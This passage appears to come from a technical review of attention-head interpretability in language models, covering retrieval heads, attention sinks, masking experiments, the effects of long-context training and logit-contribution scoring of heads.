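These shares are calculated from published averages, not from a count of heads at each step, but the conclusion holds even if individual steps are far from average. Together the two sets always contain at least 100 heads, so the number they share is at least 100 times their overlap. On average, at least 12.36 of the 12.97 active heads in Llama-3.1-8B therefore belong to the top 100, if both averages cover the same steps. If the ranking came from the same runs as the active sets, a ranking from fresh needles would probably capture a slightly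 smaller share of the active heads.

Nearly all the active heads seem to come from a fixed pool of about 100 heads rather than 20. At a typical step, about a third of the active heads are outside the top 20 and about one in twenty are outside the top 100. At least 138 of the 238 heads therefore share about 0.6 activations per step, so each is active at fewer than one step in 200 on average. Some of these activations may be accidental, because the identifier repeats characters. A head that attends most to the wrong hyphen still counts as copying when the model outputs a hyphen.

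### What masking the active heads shows

To test whether the model needs the active heads, the researchers ran the model once for each token, noted which heads were active, masked them and generated the token again. Llama-3.1-8B then failed at almost every combination of haystack length and needle depth. Masking the same average number of top-ranked or random heads caused failures at only some combinations.

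In 5,000-token haystacks, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked active heads rose to 20. Other heads became active in response but did not restore accuracy. Once at least five heads were masked, the newly active heads included between 4.5 and 7 of the fixed top 20. That count is the largest at any step of an answer, so the typical number was probably lower.

This comparison favours the active set, because the researchers chose those heads for attending to the token that the model was about to output at the step being tested. They chose the fixed set without that information, so some of its heads would have been idle at that step while unmasked heads could still copy the token. Masking the active heads would therefore do more damage even if they all came from the same pool of the top 100 heads. The result does show that the heads copying a token matter for that token. The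 researchers could test whether heads outside the pool are needed by masking only the active heads outside it.

A more practical test gave mixed results. The researchers used five heads to select passages for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, and chose the heads either at each step or once for all steps. Choosing at each step raised the F1 score from 51.0 to 55.9 in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 53.9 to 49.9 in Llama-3.2-3B. In the other three models, the gain was less than two points. A fixed choice can therefore still represent heads that vary from step to step fairly well.

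### How averages can be stable while steps vary

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They placed the same needle at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how much attention the later copy gave to the earlier one. In two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, they report that head scores "remain highly consistent across different input documents", and that one long text is therefore enough to sort the heads. They show this with maps of the scores but don't give a correlation.

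Their sparse model also shows how well a fixed set of heads can perform. They kept access to the full text in about 15% of heads and restricted the others to the first four tokens and a window of 8,192 tokens. After brief retraining, one of the models scored 85.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for the original. Reducing the share to 10% lowered accuracy on a set of maths questions from 88.2% to 79.3%, so the lower-ranked heads in the set contribute to accuracy. The retraining may have helped the model adapt to the fixed set.

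The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues average a head's score over all the needle's tokens, which removes the variation that *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* measures. Suppose a needle consists of 32 random hexadecimal characters, each one token. One head copies only the digits 0 to 9, and another copies only the letters a to f. Only one is active at each step, so their active sets never overlap. But ten of the 16 characters are digits, so the first head averages 0.625 and the second 0.375. For a single needle, the first head's score will usually fall between 0.54 and 0.71, and averaging over several needles narrows the range further. The ranking is almost the same for every document, even though the active head keeps changing.

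Donhauser and colleagues found that many heads switched between local and long-context behavior from query to query. But when they ranked heads by how often they were local, the rankings for different tasks were highly correlated. Each head's tendency to attend to distant text is stable across tasks, and the query determines whether it does so at a given step.

The query can also change how widely a retrieval head attends. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the word "Galápagos" in a long passage spread attention so widely that 90% of the weight covered about 8,000 tokens. In a needle test, two tokens received 96.6%. Differences between heads were just as large. One head needed 13,836 tokens to reach 90% at a context length of 32,000 tokens and 39,614 at 128,000, spreading out as the text grew, as dispersion predicts. Another stayed sharp, needing 55 tokens at the shorter length and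 42 at the longer. But comparing the Galápagos passage with a needle test would show a change of thousands of tokens at any length.

### Different tasks, different heads?

Which heads score highly can depend on the task, even when every task requires retrieval. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compares the scores of all heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct across tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. Most real tasks had a similarity above 0.66 with their synthetic versions. Similarity was much lower between question answering and a task that requires the model to cite the documents containing a given insight. It was lowest when the citation task's heads were scored on their attention to the text of the insight rather than to the document number that the model outputs. So even within the citation task, finding the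 insight and citing its document rely on individual heads to different degrees.

In the company-filing experiments by Anand and colleagues, removing one task's heads also harmed the other tasks, which suggests that tasks within a model share many heads rather than each having a separate mechanism. Models differed more in which sets of heads were most damaging to remove than in which tasks were vulnerable. Across the eight tasks, the accuracy losses in one model explained between 18% and 59% of the variation in losses in another.

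Some tasks therefore seem to be fragile whichever heads the model uses. If the long benchmark contains more of these tasks than the short one, removing the same heads would do more damage on the long benchmark, and a researcher might conclude that the heads become more important as the context grows. Using the same task at both lengths rules out the mix of tasks as the cause.

### Plain filler and rival statements

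Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effects of length and content in five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the total length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the filler. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was made of statements in the same form as the one about the river, with the noun drawn at random from a list of 51. Some of these statements, called rivals, gave the river a different code.

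Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% up to 32,000 tokens, and three other models were similarly unaffected up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B was the exception, dropping to 91% at 2,048 tokens. With competing filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was only 11% to 21% between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

The rivals caused nearly all of that damage. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97–100% without a rival and 25–52% with at least one. Statements about other nouns had little effect. The average number of rivals also rises as the filler grows, from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at about 32,000. If Liu had only compared short and long prompts that both had competing filler, the effect of the rivals would have looked like an effect of length.

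A rival also makes the question ambiguous, because nothing in the prompt marks 4821 as the right code. Suppose a model finds every statement about the river and gives each code the same probability, which is $1/(n+1)$ with $n$ rivals. If the model was nearly certain of the answer in the short prompt, its loss (the drop in the log-probability of the right code) is $\ln(n+1)$. For one rival this is 0.69, and Liu measured 1.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 50.5 rivals it is 3.94, and Liu measured a median of 4.76 at 32,000 tokens. By this calculation, ambiguity alone could account for about half the loss with one rival and more than 80% at the longest length.

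Liu's experiment therefore supports the claim that added length alone does little harm to retrieval better than the claim that competition makes retrieval fail, although the evidence beyond 4,000 tokens comes mainly from one small model. Statements that resemble the needle without contradicting it would be a fairer test of competition. At 4,096 tokens and above, every prompt with competing filler contained at least one statement that contradicted the needle, so the experiment did not measure the effect of resemblance alone on long prompts.

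Competing statements can also make a head appear to lose its role. In each model, Liu selected the eight heads that gave the evidence the most attention in the short prompt. Their average attention to the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 in the short prompt to 0.17–0.31 with competing filler. The attention remaining on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. But a head that attends equally to every statement about the river would also show this decline without changing what it does, because the measure counts only one of those statements. Liu notes that the link between attention and loss is predictive, not causal, because the experiment did not alter the attention.

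Distance is harder to isolate. One method hides the filler from every head but leaves the position numbers unchanged, so the evidence is still far from the question. Du and colleagues used this method to argue that length alone harms models. In Liu's retrieval task, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did not lower accuracy when it was visible. Hiding the filler leaves long gaps in the positions, which the model never encounters in training, so this method probably measures the effect of the gaps more than the effect of distance. Visible filler can also lower accuracy. At 4,096 tokens, the same model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 59.1% to 36.0% with blank space as filler, but only to 57.5% with neutral filler.

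### An experiment that separates the causes

An experiment on head roles could extend Liu's design by changing one factor at a time. The needle and the question about the river's code stay the same, except in the condition that varies the question. The lengths and counts below are examples for a model that can handle 64,000 tokens.

| Factor tested | Total length | Distance from needle to question | Similar statements | Question |
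|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8,000 to 64,000 | 4,000 | None | The river's code |
| Distance | 64,000 | 4,000 to 60,000 | None | The river's code |
| Distractors | 64,000 | 4,000 | 0 to 200 | The river's code |
| Query | 64,000 | 4,000 | None | The river's code, or a question unrelated to the text |

To test length alone, the researcher adds neutral filler before the needle, which leaves the distance between needle and question unchanged. To test distance, the researcher moves the needle within a text of fixed length. Distractors replace neutral sentences but are about other nouns, such as the code of the mountain, so the question still has only one right answer. The researcher needs several kinds of filler in case one is harmful in itself, as blank space was. The design can't hold everything constant, because adding text before the needle also moves the first token, which is often the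 sink, further from the question.

The researcher should compare heads at the same point in the answer, such as the first digit of the code, before averaging over steps. Otherwise a change in the mix of answer tokens could look like a change in the heads. The researcher should also test many different codes, because a head may copy some digits and not others.

The masking test needs separate examples for choosing heads and for testing them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) follows this rule and also shows why it matters where a head is switched off. The output matrix $W_O$ mixes the results of all the heads in a layer, so setting part of the layer's output to zero after this step affects all the heads, not just one. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects of switching heads off before and after the mixing correlated at only 0.06.

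*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, provides a suitable control. It compares the chosen heads with the same number of random heads from each layer, drawn from outside the retrieval heads. If $t$ is the score after masking the chosen heads $S$, and $\bar r$ is the average score after masking random ones, the effect is

$$E(S) = \bar{r} - t$$

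Subtracting from $\bar r$ excludes the harm that masking any heads in those layers would do. Measuring $E(S)$ for one fixed set of heads in every condition would show whether the model's dependence on them changes with length, distance or distractors. Each comparison should use conditions in which the unmasked model answers well, because masking can't lower accuracy much when it is already low.

If the heads' attention to the needle falls as neutral filler grows but $E(S)$ stays the same, their pattern label has changed but their role probably hasn't. If $E(S)$ falls while accuracy without masking stays high, other heads are probably taking over. Selecting heads again in that condition would identify them, and repeating the selection on a second sample would show how much of the difference is noise. The same changes along the row for distance or distractors would point to those causes instead.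 The factors may interact, since a head could still work with a distant needle or with 200 similar statements but not with both. The researcher would have to test the extreme values together as well as separately.

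## What does training on long texts do to head roles?

Training on long texts changes a model's weights, so it could change a head's role at every context length, including short ones. Developers usually train a model on short texts first, then extend its context length with a much smaller amount of training on long texts. If this second stage changed head roles, researchers would have to relabel the heads of every extended model.

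### Retrieval heads before and after extension

Wu and colleagues claim that retrieval heads form while a model trains on short texts, and that the model keeps using the same heads after further training on long texts. They compared the copy scores of corresponding heads in three base models and three models derived from them.

| Base model | Derived model | What changed | Correlation of copy scores |
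|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | Longer context | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Training as a chat assistant | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B | Conversion to a mixture of experts | 0.91 |

(A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token.) Correlations between models from different families were all below 0.1. This is unsurprising because training starts from random weights and heads are numbered arbitrarily, so head 19 of layer 16 in one family does not correspond to the head with the same number in another.

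Only the Llama pair tests a longer context, and its correlation of 0.84 leaves some room for change. Wu and colleagues call the coefficient Spearman in one sentence and Pearson in the next. A Pearson coefficient of 0.84 would mean that the base model's scores account for 71% of the variation in the extended model's, and a few high-scoring heads could produce most of that agreement. A Spearman coefficient would compare the rank order of all heads, although roughly half or more of them tie at zero. Neither coefficient would reveal a uniform change, such as every score doubling.

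The two Llama models also have different context lengths. The base model, Llama-2-7B, can handle about 4,000 tokens, so only the two shortest of the 20 standard test lengths fit. If both models were given the same tests, the base model's scores come almost entirely from short prompts, while the extended model's come from prompts of up to 50,000 tokens. The correlation of 0.84 would then be more impressive, because it would hold despite a change in prompt length as well as a change in weights.

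Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, offer a cleaner test because they controlled the whole training history. They trained nine models with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch, with three runs for each of three head sizes. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144. Before training on the longer sequences, 52 heads across the nine models had a copy score of at least 0.1, and 51 of them still did afterwards. (These totals come from the published averages over three runs.) Tokui and colleagues had to rescale the models' attention scores to test them before extension, but they did not change any weights.

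Retrieval heads can therefore form on sequences 1/64 as long as those the model later handles, and nearly all of them remain retrieval heads after context extension. The total also rose to 65, including 14 heads that had not qualified before.

### 200 billion tokens of long-context training

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, tracked a much larger model during context extension. Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. They extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on another 200 billion tokens. Documents longer than 32,000 tokens made up 75% of the data. These were mostly web pages, books, scientific papers and code. The rest was short text similar to the original training data. They also raised the base of the rotary encoding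 from 500,000 to 2 million.

They computed each head's copy score at six checkpoints, using needle tests adapted from LongBio, a long-context benchmark. They placed the correct answer in the input and measured the attention at each answer token, so a head's score did not depend on whether the model would have answered correctly. This removes one weakness of the original method. They then compared the 30 highest-scoring heads at neighbouring checkpoints.

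| Training stage (tokens) | Shared heads in the top 30 | Head overlap (Jaccard index) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Two random sets of 30 heads would share fewer than one head on average. At least 93% of the top 30 carried over in each stage after the first, although these stages were longer. The early shift of six heads is probably related to the new rotary base, not only to the long documents.

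Liang and colleagues conclude that the original training largely determines which heads retrieve, and that long-context training amplifies them. Heads that already copied now copy more of the needle. During long-context training, the average score of the initial retrieval heads rose, and so did the number of heads above the cut-off of 0.1. A rising count can also be amplification, since a head that goes from 0.08 to 0.12 becomes a "retrieval head" without doing anything new. Reassignment would mean that heads with scores near zero became the highest-scoring heads, while the previous top heads no longer scored highly.

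Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can hide a slow drift. The five stages replaced 6, 1, 2, 2 and 2 of the top 30 heads. If no head that dropped out ever returned, the first and last sets would share only 17 heads, an overlap of 0.40. The true figure is probably higher, because heads near the bottom of the top 30 may drop out and come back. Comparing the first and last sets directly would show the actual overlap.

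A top-30 list also covers under 3% of the model's heads, and it can't show what happened to local heads, sinks or heads that find the needle without copying it. The starting model could already handle 32,000 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about whether its retrieval heads first formed on short texts. The experiment by Tokui and colleagues provides better evidence on that question.

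The benefits of amplification hardly show up in accuracy. Hunyuan-A13B's needle score was close to its maximum after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% beyond 50 billion. But the perplexity of the correct answer kept falling until about 150 billion, which means the model was still giving that answer a higher probability. Liang and colleagues also varied the amount of text before the needle while keeping the distance from needle to question fixed. More text made the correct answer less probable before the extra training, but made little difference afterwards over most distances. Long-context training therefore reduced the effect of length itself, at least for this task.

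Liang and colleagues suggest using retrieval heads to monitor training, since the heads' average score correlated at 0.90 with results on RULER questions after light fine-tuning. That correlation is based on six checkpoints. Any two quantities that improve during training will correlate across checkpoints, so the result doesn't show that stronger retrieval heads caused the better answers.

### Better retrieval with frozen heads

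A head can get better at retrieval without any change to its own matrices. Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-context stage with $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ frozen in every layer, so only the rest of the model, mainly the token vectors and feed-forward networks, could learn. They measured the gain on RULER relative to the unextended models, averaged across lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

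| Head dimension | Gain with frozen attention matrices | Further gain from training them too |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.01 | 2.19 |
| 256 | 3.97 | 1.85 |
| 512 | 7.35 | 2.32 |

The models with the widest heads achieved about three quarters of the improvement without any change to the matrices that define a head, while those with the narrowest heads improved only when these matrices changed. Attention also became more concentrated in the models where these matrices were frozen, because the heads received different inputs from the layers around them.

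Training may change a head's role without changing the head itself. If a frozen head's copy score rises, the cause lies elsewhere in the model. Tokui and colleagues report benchmark scores for the frozen models but not scores for individual heads, so it is unclear how much of the amplification in Hunyuan-A13B happened this way.

### Where sinks come from

Long-context training mostly preserves retrieval heads, but the evidence on sinks is less settled. Two groups varied the training context length and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about why sinks form.

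Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, varying which positions in a sequence counted towards the training loss. If only positions from 1,024 onwards count, the model still reads the earlier tokens but never has to make a prediction from a short context. They measured the share of heads with a sink using Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 and 64-token texts.

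| Positions that count in training | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% |

Changing the maximum length had little effect on the sinks, but removing short contexts made most of them disappear. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. When distant tokens don't help with a prediction, a head can put its spare attention weight on the first token instead of spreading it over the distant ones.

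Another of their experiments supports the idea that a sink works as an off switch. They gave each head a gate, a learned multiplier on its output that depends on the current token's state. With this explicit switch, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. With a fixed gate, which can't respond to the text, the share fell only to 41.3%.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain sinks as protection against over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' states can become too similar to be useful. A sink slows this down because a head that attends to it adds little to the tokens' states. To make this precise, they bound how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the start can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

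$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(1)}\,\bar a^{(2)} \cdots \bar a^{(L)}$$

$C$ is a constant of the model, and each $\bar a^{(\ell)}$ is the attention along one step of the path, summed over heads, plus a residual-stream term when the path stays at the same token. A path with three steps of 0.2 contributes 0.008. If sinks take half the attention at each step, it contributes 0.001. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, and a smaller bound doesn't prove that the actual effect is smaller.

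They therefore tested it on Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", with and without the special token that marks the start of the text. The change spread much further through the model without that token, which normally serves as the sink. This fits the theory, but removing the token may also disrupt a model in other ways. In one of their own small models, trained with the token always present, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

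Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, at different sequence lengths. All the models reached similar losses, but sinks were nearly absent at a length of 128 and became more common with length, until the trend levelled off. The over-mixing explanation predicts this increase, since longer sequences give each token more others to mix with.

The measurements conflict less than the explanations. Barbero and colleagues varied the longest context but never removed the short ones, because they trained on every position. Sun and colleagues got their clearest result by removing the short ones. They also varied the longest context, and found almost as many sinks at a maximum of 256 tokens as at 4,096. That doesn't fit well with steady growth, but their models were about 60 times as large as Barbero and colleagues' and trained on 20 times as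 many tokens. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks build up during training, so the larger models may already have reached the plateau.

The two explanations make different predictions for a model trained only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096. If sinks protect against over-mixing, this model should need them at least as much as any other. Sun and colleagues found few sinks in it, but they used texts of 64 tokens, far shorter than any context from which the model had learned to predict. Its heads might still form sinks at 4,000 tokens, so measuring the same models at that length would be a much better test of the two explanations.

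Neither experiment shows what extension does to existing sinks, because both groups trained their models from scratch. Ordinary long-context training makes short contexts rare but doesn't remove them, so sinks that formed in the original training would still have some use. In a 64,000-token document, the first 1,024 positions are 1.6% of the total, and Liang and colleagues also kept a quarter of their data short.

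### How architecture limits what training can do

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data and extended the context of each to 64,000 tokens in the same way. The models differed in how they normalize their internal vectors, whether heads share keys and values, whether some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent text, and whether the original training used sequences of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Scores on HELMET, a suite of long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens, although the models had looked almost identical on short texts.

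Most of these choices did little harm alone but a lot in combination. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model whose heads had their own keys and values, and by 9 points on average where heads shared them. Even after extension on 50 billion tokens, the worst architecture scored below what the Llama 3 architecture had reached after 1 billion.

The most harmful single choice was QK norm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard length before the dot product, usually to keep training stable. The harm may come from the limit this puts on attention scores. If a head's queries and keys have 128 entries and the standard length is $\sqrt{128}$, their scaled dot product can't exceed $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. But when background tokens score around 0, a needle needs a score of about 11.8 to hold half the weight at 128,000 tokens. QK norm therefore makes very sharp attention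 harder to achieve, although learned multipliers can raise the limit, and some versions normalize all the heads in a layer together, which lets individual heads reach higher scores.

Bertsch and colleagues measured each head's entropy at positions 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000 in 100 long documents to see how the models' attention differed. They also measured the sink share, the share of attention on the first 100 tokens. Dispersion alone would lower this share at later positions.

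Models with more attention on the sink did better on long texts, and sink share explained 38% of the variation in scores. QK norm reduced the sink share, so it may account for much of this link even if sinks aren't useful in themselves. Still, the result is a reason to doubt Sun and colleagues' claim that developers can remove sinks without harming the model. They measured harm by perplexity, which predicted long-context performance poorly in the 26 models. The entropy result is harder to interpret, because Bertsch and colleagues report that QK norm lowers entropy and that high entropy is a good sign, whereas earlier work they cite found that QK norm raises it.

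Bertsch and colleagues also looked for retrieval heads. At the end of the prompt, models with QK norm put less attention on the needle, but attention to the needle was at most slightly related to benchmark scores. Retrieval scores, measured as the models wrote correct answers, were very low in all of them. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the models may be too weak for the method to identify retrieval heads reliably, or that some other mechanism governs long-context ability this early in training. Weakness alone seems an incomplete explanation, since Tokui and colleagues found heads that scored above the usual cut-off in models less than a tenth the size, after less training. But the two groups scored heads differently, and computing both scores on the same models would show whether the results differ because of the heads or the scoring method.

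### Fewer, wider heads

Head dimension, the length of a head's query and key vectors, also affects which labels appear. At a fixed total size, a model can have many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. In Sun and colleagues' models, the share of heads with a sink rose from 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 per layer to 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256. They argue that a wider head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

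Tokui and colleagues found a similar pattern for retrieval. Their 0.6-billion-parameter models ended with an average of 6 to 8 retrieval heads, whatever the head dimension. But these made up 7% of the heads that could attend to the whole text at dimension 128, 17% at 256 and 26% at 512. Wu and colleagues' finding that about 5% of heads retrieve may therefore depend on how many heads developers divide each layer into.

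Wider heads also retrieved better. When head dimension grew from 128 to 512, average RULER scores rose from 31.3 to 41.2 in the small models and from 35.9 to 50.9 in models with 3 billion parameters. Scores on short tasks hardly differed. The evidence is thin, because repeated runs of the small models had a standard deviation of 4 to 8 points and each large model had only one run. Widening only the queries and keys helped more than widening only the values, which suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right token rather than carrying its content.

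### Training aimed at retrieval heads

Training may amplify retrieval heads as a side effect, but Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, try to do it on purpose with a method called RetMask. They switch off a model's retrieval heads and have this damaged version answer ordinary chat requests. They then train the intact model to prefer its own answers to the damaged version's. The training texts are short, averaging about 64 tokens for the request and 495 for the answer.

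Llama-3.1-8B's HELMET score at 128,000 tokens rose by 2.28 points, from 46.40 to 48.68. Qwen3-8B's rose by 0.89 points, from 44.73 to 45.62. Olmo-3-7B, which can handle only 64,000 tokens, scored 35.07 at that length both before and after.

Part of Llama's gain did not depend on retrieval heads, since the score still rose to 47.19 when Ma and Okazaki masked the same number of other heads to produce the bad answers. Summarization accounts for about a third of RetMask's total gain, and masking other heads improved summarization slightly more than RetMask did. Masking retrieval heads specifically helped on tasks that require finding and referring to passages. Re-ranking passages by relevance improved from 13.73 to 18.16 with RetMask but fell to 11.38 with other heads masked. Answering with citations improved from 3.09 to 5.25 with RetMask and to 3.45 with other heads masked. For Qwen3 at 128,000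 tokens, masking random heads gave a score of 45.86, slightly better than masking retrieval heads.

Ma and Okazaki attribute the differences between models to how concentrated their retrieval heads are. In Llama-3.1, a small set of heads does most of the retrieval, so masking them produces answers that lack specifically that ability. In Olmo-3, retrieval is spread more evenly over many heads, so masking some of them gives a less specific contrast. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models that differ in many other ways. For example, Qwen3 and Olmo-3 use QK norm, while Llama-3.1 does not. Ma and Okazaki also used a lower cut-off for retrieval heads in Qwen3 and Olmo-3, 0.05 instead of 0.1.

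The benchmark gains could come from changes in the retrieval heads or from the rest of the model learning to make better use of what those heads already supplied, because the training objective compares whole answers and doesn't target any particular head's weights. Comparing copy scores before and after RetMask, and adding a training run with the attention matrices frozen, would help distinguish these explanations.

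## Can a head's role be read from its attention map?

Most of the labels in the sections above start from an attention map, but a head's effect on the answer also depends on the values it reads and on how later layers use its output.

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly using small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and had a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that a word's attention weight was a poor guide to how much deleting the word changed the prediction, with an average rank correlation of about 0.3 on film reviews. They could also often substitute very different weights and get nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the substitute weights separately for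 each text, and that no trained model had produced them. They trained complete models that matched the original predictions with different attention weights, but the new weights were poor guides for a simpler model that looks at each word on its own. On film reviews, that model's F1 score was 0.700 with the new weights and 0.905 with the original ones. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) described models trained so that their actual weights would mislead an observer. The dispute ended without a general answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether an explanation only has to be plausible or must match the model's actual computation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of the evidence came from networks with one attention mechanism, unlike transformers.

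Jain and Wallace suspected that attention correlated weakly with a gradient-based measure of importance because the recurrent network had blended information from other words into each position before the attention layer read it. When they used a network that processes each word separately, the correlation rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews. The same problem should affect every transformer head above the first layer.

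### Scoring a head by what it writes

The copy score gives a head credit only if the token it attends to most is the one the model outputs. Suppose a long text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower", and the question asks which character lives in France. A head that attends most to "Tower" can make "Yuki" more likely, since earlier heads may have added information about Yuki at that position. The head still gets no credit, because the model outputs "Yuki" rather than "Tower".

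Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a score, LOCOS, that measures what the head writes. It starts from the way a model computes logits. Apart from a final normalization, the logit of token $y$ is the dot product of the last running state with a learned vector $u_y$. Each head adds its output to the running state, so the part that comes from source token $j$ contributes directly to the answer's logit by

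$$\phi_{ij} = a_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

A head can give a token a high attention weight and still have a $\phi$ near zero if what it writes from that token is unrelated to the answer.

The next step compares the needle with the rest of the text. If $D$ is the set of needle tokens and $n$ the number of tokens so far, then

$$\text{contrast}_i = \sum_{j \in D} \phi_{ij} \;-\; \frac{|D|}{n-|D|}\sum_{j \notin D} \phi_{ij}$$

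The second term is the average contribution to the same logit from other stretches of text as long as the needle. Subtracting it screens out heads that raise the logit of a common word wherever they attend. The LOCOS score is the average contrast over every step where the model writes a correct answer token, using only trials in which the answer was mostly right.

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text. One needle token has an attention weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki", and the whole needle adds 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, or an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the contrast is about 4.5. The rest of the text adds over 12 times as much to the logit as the needle, yet it hardly affects the contrast. The contrast therefore measures how much more a head gets from the needle than from average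 text of the same length, not how much of the head's total effect comes from the needle.

### What happens without the LOCOS heads

The experiments used six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. Gema and colleagues scored the heads on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions require understanding the needle rather than matching its words. The highest copy score of any head was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests but 0.03 on NoLiMa. With the usual cut-off of 0.1, no head would count as a retrieval head on NoLiMa.

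To test the selected heads, they replaced each one's query with an average query from 50 trials, so that its attention no longer depended on the content of the current token. They used ROUGE-L, which is 1 for a full match, to measure how much of the correct answer the model produced on 800 new trials. Without this replacement, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| Method used to choose 50 heads in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L after ablation |
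|---|---|
| Copy score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copy score on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention weights only, with the needle contrast | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating up to 50 random heads never lowered the score below 0.358. Ablating the LOCOS heads lowered it to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

The third row is the most relevant to attention maps because it uses only information that a map shows. It makes the same comparison between the needle and other text, but replaces $\phi_{ij}$ with the plain weight $a_{ij}$. It still did far more damage than the copy score. About half of LOCOS's advantage over the copy score in this model therefore comes from dropping the requirement of a literal match and comparing the needle with other text. The rest comes from measuring what the heads write.

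The benefit of measuring the output varied across models. It was large in Qwen3-32B, where the attention-only version left a score of 0.346, and in Gemma-3-12B. The two versions were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. In Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version did better, and ablating the 20 heads it chose left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues tried correcting LOCOS for the transformations that later layers apply. The correction helped when they ablated many heads but worsened the choice of the top few, so the Gemma-3-27B result remains mostly unexplained.

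Because LOCOS picks heads that push towards the right answer, ablating them might hurt performance even if they had nothing to do with retrieval. As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as pushing towards the answer mainly from outside the needle. The models answered about as well as before. But their derivation shows that a head can also get a negative score by attending to the needle and lowering the right answer's logit, and there is no reason to expect removing such a head to hurt performance. A better control would include only heads that raise the answer's logit from outside the needle.

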